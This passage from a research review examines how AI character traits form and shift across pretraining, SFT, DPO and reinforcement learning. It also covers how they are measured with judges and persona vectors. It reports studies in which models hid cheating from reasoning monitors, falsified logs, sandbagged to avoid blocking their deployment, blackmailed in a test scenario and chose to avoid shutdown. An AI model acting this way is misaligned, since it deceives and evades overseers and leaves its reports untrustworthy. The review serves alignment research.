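The interval above describes two particular checkpoints, and a second run of the same training may give a quite different result. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran one training procedure 60 times on Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, and got 60 somewhat different characters.

Zhong trained the model with GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, mostly moral dilemmas and questions about the model itself. Each step used four prompts, with 16 responses to each. After every response, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. In half of the runs, the request for a reward included a statement that the model was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. The other runs omitted this statement. Every 50 steps, the current checkpoint answered 62 held-out prompts.

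All the runs began with the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the trained models claimed human-like feelings, and others professed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party. One produced strings of hyphenated words. Another praised its own work in its answers: "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." One called itself the Guardian Angel of China, while the original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba.

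Zhong calls this a toy project. A model that sets its own reward is far less constrained than one rewarded for correct mathematics, so ordinary RLVR runs may differ much less. Still, given this experiment, it is hard to attribute a change of character to a training method from one run.

A claim that reinforcement learning makes models colder needs several training runs with different random seeds, each treated as one observation. Suppose five runs change the warmth score by −5, +1, −9, +2 and −4 points. The average is −3, but the standard error across runs is about 2, so it isn't clear that the method reduces warmth, even though the first run alone might show a highly significant drop on McNemar's test. A developer deciding whether to release one particular checkpoint can still rely on that prompt-level test.

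Zhong's results also show that yes-or-no questions can be misleading. Before training, the model always denied having feelings or being conscious. Many later checkpoints said that they had feelings or were conscious, but many of these answered yes to nearly any question. Zhong therefore also plotted the results without the models that said yes excessively.

A test can cancel a model's bias toward answering yes by pairing opposite questions, such as "Do you care what happens to your users?" and "Are you indifferent to what happens to your users?" The score is the rate of yes answers to the first question minus the rate of yes answers to the second, so a model that says yes to everything scores zero. A few questions whose answer is plainly no, such as "Have you ever climbed Everest?", would reveal the bias directly.

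### Self-description and conduct

Even an unbiased answer to "Do you care about your users?" is only the model's description of itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions predict behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models standard personality questionnaires, then set them tasks adapted from psychology. To measure sycophancy, for example, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after reading that a user disagreed. To measure honesty, they compared each model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

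Only about 24 per cent of the associations between a questionnaire trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The largest models matched the human direction more often, but only Qwen3 235B, at 82 per cent, was clearly above chance.

The test is harder to pass than it needs to be because it compares models with humans. A model might be consistently agreeable in its words and conduct without its agreeableness predicting conformity as it does in people. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers told models to adopt an agreeable persona, which greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed their conformity (0.03).

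*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* suggests that this average hides differences between models. Agreeable personas made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B noticeably more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on other models. Self-description may therefore predict behavior in some models, but a researcher would have to test the behavior to find out which.

Later training can teach a model what to say about itself. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave much steadier questionnaire answers than their base models, with about 40 per cent less variation on the main personality traits. This could mean that a character is taking shape, or equally that the model is learning a standard set of answers. Self-report scores should therefore have their own line on the chart and never be averaged with scores for conduct.

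### Overlap between traits

A test of conduct can still measure the wrong trait, and warmth and sycophancy are the hardest pair to separate. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses to be warmer while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged, then finetuned five models on the rewritten versions. On questions with checkable answers, the warmer models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

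To distinguish sycophancy from ignorance, the researchers asked each question with and without the user's mistaken belief. An error is sycophantic if the model answers correctly when the belief is left out, rather than being wrong both times. The researchers also finetuned three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so finetuning alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm replies were shorter, but the increase in errors was still 7 points after adjusting for length.

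Part of the overlap may come from how warmth was defined. The instructions for warm rewriting called for validating language along with empathy and an informal tone, and a model trained to validate people's feelings might easily validate their mistakes too. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold texts may differ in more than warmth. The experiment shows that one common way of making models warmer also makes them less reliable, but it doesn't establish whether every way does.

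A falling warmth score can mean that a model has become less warm or only that it has become less sycophantic. If reinforcement learning makes a model stop praising bad ideas, a judge with a loose rubric will record a loss of warmth. The prompts should include both users who are right and users who are wrong, to distinguish the two causes. A model that has only become less sycophantic will agree less with the users who are wrong but remain friendly to both groups.

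Other pairs of traits can change together unexpectedly. *Side Effects of Character Training* examines 11 versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained by Maiya and colleagues to have a different character. It uses EigenBench, in which models respond to moral dilemmas and other models choose the response that better fits a written description of a trait, without knowing which model wrote which. EigenBench turns these choices into ratings similar to Elo ratings in chess. Training a model for a trait raised its rating on that trait by 156 points on average.

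Testing each version only on the trait it was trained for would have missed changes in its other traits. The version trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points for misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the version trained to be misaligned. Training for a loving character slightly reduced general goodness, and training for goodness made the model less loving.

The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the original model was instructed, rather than trained, to be sarcastic. The judges treated its exaggerated irony as a performance, so they could evidently tell some kinds of sarcasm from malice. The link could still depend on EigenBench's method, because the trained models also serve as judges, and judges whose own behaviour ranks higher have more influence. The study acknowledges that this weighting makes little sense for misalignment, where the highest-ranked judges are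 the least trustworthy. Scoring several traits with one outside judge, in a separate pass for each, would be a cleaner test.

### When the measure becomes the reward

All these precautions fail if training rewards the score itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reading that reasoning can help catch a model cheating on a task, since models often mention what they are about to do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results from a small run that was not part of any production model, in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

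During training, features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, and the share of cheats it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Over the same period, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone relying on those terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop talking about cheating.

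A simple model explains why this happens. Suppose a response's score is s = v + e, where v is the trait and e is the judge's error, and the two vary independently with normal distributions. If training selects responses with higher scores, the share of the gain that comes from the trait is

σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

where σ_v and σ_e are the standard deviations of v and e across the model's responses. At first, responses might vary a lot in real warmth (σ_v = 10) and less in the judge's error (σ_e = 5), so 80 per cent of the gain is real. Once nearly all the responses are warm, σ_v might fall to 2, and then only 14 per cent is. The rest comes from whatever the judge wrongly rewards. If those errors follow a pattern, the model can learn to exploit them on purpose, as it were, and the score may go on rising after the trait has begun to decline.

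Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced a mild version of this effect. They selected values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, and wrote rubrics that either emphasised these values or played them down. They then used the judge's scores to train Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than the others. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

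Training can also make an auditor unreliable. When Rosu and Wang rewarded an auditor with a score derived from Petri for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. It did this less when a judge instead compared two investigations of the same target, but false accusations stayed rare only if the training included some harmless targets.

Developers can weaken a measure without training on it, by using it to choose a checkpoint. If 12 checkpoints are equally warm and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest-scoring one will appear about three points warmer than it is. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes that error. It also helps to keep a second judge, with its own prompts and rubric, out of training and selection. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's stay level, the model has probably learned to raise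 the first judge's scores without becoming warmer. But if both judges score flattery as warmth, their scores will rise together and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

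## Which traits have been seen to hold or change, and at which stage of training?

The most direct evidence from a commercial model suggests that SFT shapes its character more than later stages do. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only been pretrained and then finetuned on Gemini's usual SFT data. The production versions had also been through every later stage, including reinforcement learning.

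The SFT-only and production Gemini models scored about the same on every measure. The researchers used a single-prompt version of Petri to measure how often each model made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma and how often it seemed aware of being tested. They also tested for unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful, and cheating on a programming task timed by a script that the model couldn't edit. Automated judges looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The researchers had not expected the models to score so similarly, and they caution that the result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

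The comparison covers only the start and end of the process, so it would miss a trait that was lost partway through and then trained back. It also can't show where the traits first came from, because the responses in SFT data often come from an older model, which may itself have been through reinforcement learning.

### Traits inherited from a teacher

A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, traced three odd traits of SFT-only Gemini: it expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

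The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and finetuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on them several times, changing only the teacher, the model that wrote the responses. The student still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did little of either when trained on Olmo's original responses, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also moved the student towards their own rates of these behaviours. The distress fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

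Deleting the training examples that seemed to cause a trait did not remove the trait. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's, the student stopped doubting the date, but when they dropped the prompts, the doubt remained. The results were the same for blackmail, with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Milder examples elsewhere in the data may have been enough to teach the trait, or the student may have inferred the missing behaviour from the rest of the teacher's character. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar failure in Olmo, where removing the examples most closely linked to a broad behaviour often worked less well than removing examples at random.

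A developer could therefore delete every cold reply from the SFT data and still end up with a cold model. Choosing a warm teacher would probably work better. The same effect also complicates the Gemini result. If reinforcement learning made one generation of a model curt, and that model then generated the SFT data for the next, a comparison within the second generation would make SFT look like the cause of the curtness.

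### Opinions during SFT and preference optimisation

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of three to eight billion parameters and tested checkpoints throughout training, not just at the start and end. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

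Opinions shifted early in SFT, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, the probability of a neutral answer from the three-billion-parameter Llama rose by 0.38 when it trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Most of that rise came in the first tenth of training. When it trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the opinions in the datasets, although neither dataset exists to teach opinions about immigration. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

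Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training. One was DPO and another was SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. The third was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that here used a reward model trained on preferences. They conclude that preference training on popular datasets causes little or no drift, because the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets tend to express similar opinions and differ mainly in style. To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer on immigration:

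| Algorithm | UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset | Synthetic pairs, supportive response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The DPO row fits the explanation very well, but PPO and SimPO moved opinion slightly more on the ordinary dataset than on the one designed to move it. SimPO's shift of 0.18 on ordinary data is also larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced in SFT, so "little or no drift" is too strong a summary. It is safer to conclude that the amount of drift depends on the data and the algorithm together.

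PPO probably shifted opinions only slightly because its KL penalty discourages the model from departing from the SFT version. When Bhatia and colleagues weakened the penalty, opinions drifted further. A trait that holds under a strong penalty might therefore change under a weaker one, even with the same reward.

### How preference data made Olmo less cautious

Olmo 3 is a useful case because its preference data is public. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested the seven-billion-parameter Instruct model at five stages: the base model, after SFT on reasoning, after SFT on instructions, after DPO and after RLVR. Each of the test's 43,960 questions sets two values against each other, such as playfulness against sensitivity about mental health. The study used the answers to rank 265 values at each stage.

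Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, attribute most of the change during DPO to the model refusing less often. For many of the safer values, a group that includes "trauma responsiveness", the test gives its highest score to a refusal. A model that became more willing to answer difficult questions could therefore score lower on such values without becoming any less concerned for the person asking. The ranking of values changed least during RLVR, perhaps because the rewards at that stage came only from automatic checks.

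Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They tested four Llama and Olmo models with between seven and 70 billion parameters. DPO made all four more likely to comply with harmful requests. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests, which suggests that the models became less likely to refuse in general.

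Particular training examples were part of the cause. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt that asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The preferred response complies, and the rejected one refuses. After training on such data, a model complied with a request to describe an illegal gun modification for a thriller, which its SFT version had declined. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, that they could change one component and compare the result with the official model because Olmo's checkpoints and training recipes are public.

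The researchers could also predict many of the changes before training. They ran the preferred and rejected responses through the SFT model and recorded which internal features were more active for the preferred ones. Across the whole dataset, these differences explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how the features changed during DPO (R² = 0.9). For changes specific to one kind of prompt, they explained 58 per cent.

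An ordinary test would have missed some of the changes that appeared only with certain prompts. Scores on general sycophancy benchmarks were already high after SFT and barely changed during DPO. But the model became more likely to praise users' profound-sounding but meaningless ideas about physics, to which the SFT version had responded neutrally. When answering questions about sensitive subjects, it also began to provide many more links to resources, nearly all of them invented. This could easily look like greater care, because caring replies often direct people to help.

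Bhalla and colleagues could strengthen or weaken some traits deliberately by changing the reward to

r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s is a score for the unwanted trait and λ sets the strength of the correction. This restored refusals of harmful requests, and with the sign reversed it made a model more playful, at a slight cost in general ability if pushed far. It did little for general sycophancy, even with a large λ, probably because the preference data contained few examples from which the model could learn the difference.

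### Dispositions from pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training erases what a model absorbs in pretraining. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In one version, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high. Another version had documents about AI systems behaving badly, and a third had no added documents.

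The researchers then posed scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The base model with no added documents chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the one trained on added documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9 per cent of the time. A difference remained after both models went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first finished model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the second chose it 9 per cent.

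The documents about bad behaviour raised the base model's rate from 45 to 51 per cent, but after SFT and DPO that model did better than the one with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. So a disposition can affect how a model responds to later training without persisting in its original form. The study used multiple-choice questions and one training run per condition, and did not include RLVR.

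OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) covered the missing stage. The company took a pretrained model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and made three versions: one finetuned on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, one on the same number about bad behaviour, and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. This training excluded safety data, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

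On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions stayed in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most tests of chat behaviour, the "good" and "bad" versions scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with no documents. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the versions did not differ significantly on average. The documents' moral content therefore had a lasting effect only on questions much like the documents. Training on text about alignment in any form may make a model more sensitive to it. OpenAI also used much less text than the original study and added it only after pretraining, so the effect might last longer with more text or if the text were added earlier.

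### Why one run is stable and another is not

In the studies so far, reinforcement learning with automatic checks changed traits fairly little. The best-known exception is the 2025 Anthropic study mentioned earlier, in which learning to cheat in training also made the model misaligned in other ways.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI looked for the same effect in its reasoning model o3 and did not find it. The study compared snapshots from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. OpenAI ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study on them and found no misaligned answers. In a scenario where o3 could misreport its earlier survey answers to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions was high throughout and fluctuated, but ended close to where it began. But o3 did begin to mention far more often that it might be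 in a test.

One difference between the two cases is that successful cheating stayed very rare in o3's training. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that each round of training keeps only the responses that pass an automatic check, and that a coding model cheats in 2 per cent of its attempts. Cheating always passes, while honest work on these hard problems passes 10 per cent of the time. After one round, the share of cheating is

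0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17

After two rounds it is 67 per cent, and after three it is 95 per cent.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the model's responses are friendly, and that friendly responses pass half the time while the others pass 60 per cent of the time. After three rounds of discarding the failures and training on the rest, 70 per cent are still friendly. If the two kinds pass equally often, the share doesn't change. And if a model never tries to cheat, the check can't reward cheating. The same algorithm can therefore change one trait a lot and another hardly at all, depending on how much the trait affects the chance of reward and how often the behaviour occurs to begin with. GRPO adjusts probabilities gradually and still uses the failures, but it also favours the kind of response that passes more often.

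The calculation explains how cheating can take over a training run, but not why it would make a model malicious elsewhere. As noted earlier, cheating doesn't always have that effect, and whether it does depends on what the model learns from it. So a report that a trait held steady through reinforcement learning is hard to interpret unless it also states what the training rewarded and how often the model found a way to cheat.

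### Snapshots tested by developers

Developers have many more checkpoints than they publish, and their own tests show that the stages after reinforcement learning can change behaviour a great deal. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 had a strong incentive to falsify a log of measurements. A late snapshot from the reinforcement learning stage falsified the log or misbehaved in a related way in 95.2 per cent of samples, compared with 0.7 per cent for the deployed model, after safety training. In another scenario, the model could discover that a high score on a test would prevent its deployment. The rate of misaligned actions, mainly underperforming on purpose, rose from 1.7 per cent in the snapshot to 10.8 per cent in the deployed model.

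These large shifts are compatible with the Gemini result. The o3 snapshots came before safety training, so later training still had a lot to change, whereas Gemini's SFT data may already have contained most of the behaviour Google wanted. Anyone who examined only the deployed o3 would wrongly conclude that it had always been reluctant to falsify logs. OpenAI hasn't yet established whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has learned not to state its reasoning about how it will be graded.

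Anthropic also tests snapshots, including "helpful-only" versions of Claude, without safeguards or harmlessness training, that it uses to track the growth of dangerous capabilities. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that, according to the Claude 4 system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots and used the results to guide training. nostalgebraist suspects an unstated rule of continuing until enough of the tests pass and then releasing that checkpoint. Such a rule would guarantee a good result even if the underlying problem remained. If Anthropic does follow this rule, improving scores in a system card partly reflect the developer's decisions about when to intervene and when to stop.

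### Care and warmth

Most of this evidence concerns refusals, deception, cheating, blackmail and political opinions. Developers worry about these and can score them more easily than kindness. Researchers have studied care much less, especially during long runs of reinforcement learning that reward only correct outcomes.

The closest measurement comes from OpenAI's experiment with the o4-mini-sized models. One of its chat tests, the Alignment Generalization Benchmark, measures sustained concern for human well-being. Its prompts come from twelve fields, including health, education and law, and involve hard trade-offs or long-delayed consequences. The rubrics cover concern for long-term outcomes, respect for people's agency and prosocial reasoning. Scores rose during reinforcement learning, although the training consisted of mathematics, code and reasoning questions and did not reward any of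 these traits. The models did not improve on the blackmail test, however.

This is encouraging, because we would expect the opposite if training on correct answers steadily eroded care. But longer reasoning could also explain the result. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason at greater length, and a model that considers more consequences will satisfy more of a rubric about long-term outcomes even if its care has not increased. The models may also have become better at recognising a test of their values, which OpenAI says it did not control for. And writing an answer to a dilemma is very different from noticing, during a coding task, that the user is unwell.

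Warmth has been studied even less. Ibrahim and colleagues scored it at successive checkpoints, but those came from SFT meant to increase it. Bhalla and colleagues raised playfulness, a related trait, during DPO. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits can improve them broadly, but this doesn't show whether a trait lasts when nothing rewards it. None of these studies followed a friendly tone through thousands of steps of training on mathematics or code. Olmo's public checkpoints would make a first attempt fairly easy. A researcher could give every saved checkpoint from its RLVR stage the same messages from distressed users, and score tone and concern for the person separately.

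## Can a trait be followed as a direction in the model's activations?

Each layer of a language model produces several thousand numbers for every token it processes. These numbers, called activations, can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If the points tend to lie in one region when the model writes warmly and in another when it writes coldly, the direction from the cold region to the warm one is a trait vector for warmth. A researcher can track warmth through training by measuring how far along this direction each checkpoint's activations lie. In principle, this could reveal a change even when the written responses look much the same.

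### Extracting the vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Persona Vectors* in 2025, and Lambert sets it out step by step. A language model receives the name of a trait and a short description, and writes pairs of opposing instructions. For warmth, one instruction might ask for as much warmth as possible and the other for coldness. The model under study answers the same questions under both instructions. The researcher records the activations at one layer, averages them over the tokens of each response, and subtracts one group's mean from the other's:

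v = h(+) − h(−)

Here h(+) is the mean for responses that show the trait, and h(−) is the mean for responses that suppress it. In a two-dimensional example, if h(+) is (2.0, 0.6) and h(−) is (0.2, 0.6), then v is (1.8, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0).

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as the subject of the questions, but keeps all the differences between them, including those unrelated to warmth. If the warm responses contain more exclamation marks, v will partly represent exclamation marks. A judge model can help by discarding responses that did not follow their instruction. If half of the "cold" responses were actually warm, h(−) would lie much closer to h(+), and v would be short and noisy.

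### Reading and steering

Projecting an activation h onto the vector v gives a reading, r = h · v / |v|, which is how far h extends along the direction of v. In the two-dimensional example, an activation of (1.2, 0.5) has a reading of 1.2.

Chen and colleagues found that the reading at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the response will show the trait, so a developer could notice a problem before the model writes anything. They also used readings to predict how finetuning would change a model. For each training example, they compared the activations with those of the original model along the trait vector. They flagged examples with a large difference as likely to shift the model's character. According to Lambert, this caught examples that ordinary content filters had missed.

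This kind of screening suits SFT because the examples exist before training starts. For reinforcement learning, a researcher would have to measure activations during the run and compare rewarded responses with unrewarded ones.

A reading alone is only a correlation, so the method needs a causal check. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations at every token as it writes:

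h ← h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. In Lambert's illustration, a model steered towards evil gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, recommends manipulation at 1.5, and writes extreme and harmful content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. If the vector had captured only punctuation, steering would change the punctuation but not the advice.

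Steering can also help preserve a model's character during finetuning. Chen and colleagues added the vector for an unwanted trait while training the model on data that would normally instil it. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training put less pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and the model kept more of its original character once the vector was removed.

### Four traits through the training of Olmo 3

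Base models don't reliably follow instructions, which makes extraction harder. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) worked around this by using a fictional character called Alex. They gave the model a description of Alex as, say, cruel or kind, followed by an opening such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and had it continue the text. Twenty openings and five pairs of descriptions gave 100 combinations for each trait. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to score the continuations from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence, and kept those that scored above 50 on both.

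They did this for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion tokens to 6.1 trillion. None of these traits is care or honesty, but one polite version of Alex is "warm, patient, and genuinely attentive", and one non-sycophantic version values intellectual honesty. Reversing the impoliteness and sycophancy vectors might therefore give rough vectors for warmth and honesty, but the judge scored only the original traits.

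The typical length of an activation changes a lot over pretraining, so adding the same vector at two checkpoints could be a strong push at one and a weak push at the other. The researchers corrected for this by steering with

h ← h + c · μ · v / |v|

where μ is the average length of the activations in the model they were steering. For three of the traits they set c to 0.5 throughout pretraining, which makes the push half as long as a typical activation.

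Steering first worked about 0.22 per cent of the way through pretraining, after some 13 billion tokens. The vectors may have existed earlier, but extracting them requires a model that can write coherently about Alex. Steering towards evil reached its full strength almost immediately, while humour was still only weakly steerable at the end of pretraining. The real vectors had between three and ten times as much effect as the controls, which were random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the responses.

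The early results depend on a judge that may have scored some texts too high. Two people agreed with its verdicts 91 per cent of the time, but each comparison paired a text that the judge had scored above 70 with one it had scored below 20, so the comparisons did not include close cases. The judge gave 79 to one continuation from a model steered towards sycophancy after 21 billion tokens. In the opening, a manager asks Alex whether a bad new process is an improvement. The continuation describes happy clients and an office "buzzing with excitement", but Alex flatters nobody, so some of the early steering effect may have been general cheerfulness rather than sycophancy.

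The vectors turned considerably over the course of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. They were still much closer than chance would predict, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of this scale, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, nearly a right angle. But a step of length 1 along the early vector moves the activations only 0.3 along the final one, and 0.95 at right angles to it.

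Moskvoretskii and colleagues took vectors from Olmo's pretraining checkpoints and added them to the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Vectors from the first 100 billion tokens of pretraining could steer all three versions, though later vectors generally worked better. SFT weakened the steering effect only for impoliteness. DPO weakened it for evil and sycophancy, and RLVR reduced it only slightly further. The researchers conclude that pretraining establishes the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

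That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The drop at DPO was in how much of the trait appears when researchers add the vector. Without steering, the trait was already minimal, with continuations from the base model averaging less than 2 out of 100 for evil. This distinction may explain why the result seems to conflict with Goodfire's finding that DPO made Olmo models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A model can help with a harmful request without any malice of its own, so it could become both more compliant and harder to steer towards cruelty.

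The change at SFT is harder to interpret. Steering towards evil seemed to work better after SFT than before it, which the researchers attribute to easier extraction from finetuned models. In the transfer test, however, all the vectors came from the base model, so easier extraction can't explain the improvement there. The test format may be responsible, since the base model continued sentences about Alex while the finetuned versions answered in a chat. The three later versions all used the chat format, so the comparison between SFT, DPO and RLVR is more reliable.

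The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Most of the results were similar, but the finished Apertus was generally easier to steer than the finished Olmo. Evil was the exception. Evil vectors from before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished version, so early vectors do not always remain usable after later training.

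### When the direction rotates

If a trait's direction turns during training, a reading along the original direction will be misleading. Suppose the original direction is (1, 0), and the mean activation on a fixed set of prompts moves from (1.2, 0.5) before reinforcement learning to (0.4, 1.0) afterwards. The reading falls from 1.2 to 0.4, as though two-thirds of the trait had gone. But suppose a new extraction from the later checkpoint gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading along it is

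0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.04

which is only 13 per cent below the original 1.2. The model may have kept most of the trait and begun to represent it differently.

A researcher can keep the original vector, refit it at every checkpoint, or freeze part of the model so that the direction can't turn. Each choice risks a different error:

| Measurement | Reading in the example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
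| Fixed: use the starting checkpoint's vector throughout | 1.2 to 0.4 | Rotation looks like loss |
| Refitted: extract a new vector from each checkpoint | 1.2 to 1.04 | The new vector measures something else, or has a different scale |
| Frozen-layer: stop training from changing the layers up to the one measured | Changes only if the model's text changes | Misses changes in later layers, and the run is no longer an ordinary one |

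Refitting can hide a real loss. As long as the model can act warm and cold on request, extraction will find some direction that separates the two, even if the model no longer uses it in ordinary conversation. A reading of 1.04 along a new vector is also not directly comparable with 1.2 along the old one. A better measure is the position of an ordinary response between the two extremes of the same checkpoint:

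position = (r − r(−)) / (r(+) − r(−))

where r(+) and r(−) are the readings of h(+) and h(−). At the starting checkpoint the extremes are at 2.0 and 0.2, so a reading of 1.2 is 56 per cent of the way up. If the later checkpoint's extremes are at 1.92 and 0.12 along the new direction, 1.04 is 51 per cent of the way up, which is a small decline. This still assumes that the two checkpoints are equally warm when told to be warm and equally cold when told to be cold, which a judge model can check.

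Freezing the layers up to the measured one removes the problem of rotation. Every checkpoint then produces the same activations there for the same text, so the reading changes only when the model writes something different. But training has to make all its changes in the remaining layers, and might affect the trait differently as a result. An easier alternative is to train the model normally, run each checkpoint's responses through the starting checkpoint, and take the readings there. This scores the later model's text but doesn't measure its own activations.

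It would be sensible to report the fixed and refitted readings, along with the cosine between the two vectors. If the cosine is 0.98, rotation is unlikely to explain a large fall in the fixed reading. In the example, the cosine is 0.6 and rotation explains most of the fall.

The size of this problem remains unclear for reinforcement learning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how far the vectors rotated during pretraining and, for later stages, tested whether steering still worked. Successful steering doesn't rule out a large rotation, since vectors 73 degrees away from the final direction could still steer the model.

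### Represented, active or driving behaviour

A model can represent a trait without the representation being active in ordinary use, and the representation can be active without driving the model's behaviour, so each of the three needs its own evidence. Similarly, a crime novelist understands cruelty in detail and thinks about it while writing a villain, but may never do anything cruel.

A researcher can show that a model represents warmth by testing whether the direction separates warm from cold responses that were not used to extract it. To show that the representation is active, the researcher can measure the activation along that direction while the model answers ordinary messages with no instruction about its character. Showing that the direction drives behaviour requires changing this activation while the model answers the same messages. If setting it to a neutral level makes the model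 reply coldly to distressed users, the direction contributes to the model's kindness. If the replies stay just as kind, either the direction has no role in them or the model has another way to produce them.

Adding a large vector is a weaker test, because it shows only that the trait can appear. The finished Olmo model still writes crueller text when researchers add the evil vector, but that isn't evidence that it has retained an evil character. Similarly, if a kindness vector still steers a model after reinforcement learning, this shows that later layers can still turn that direction into kind text, not that the model is still kind.

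Interventions within a model's normal range are more informative. Lambert describes one from *The Assistant Axis* by Christina Lu and colleagues, the study with the distressed user who wanted to talk only to the model. They extracted vectors for more than 275 characters, from engineers to tricksters, and defined an axis as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of these roles. During the conversation, the model's reading along this axis fell turn by turn. The researchers then set a minimum reading τ, at the 25th percentile of the model's usual values. With v scaled to length 1, their rule was

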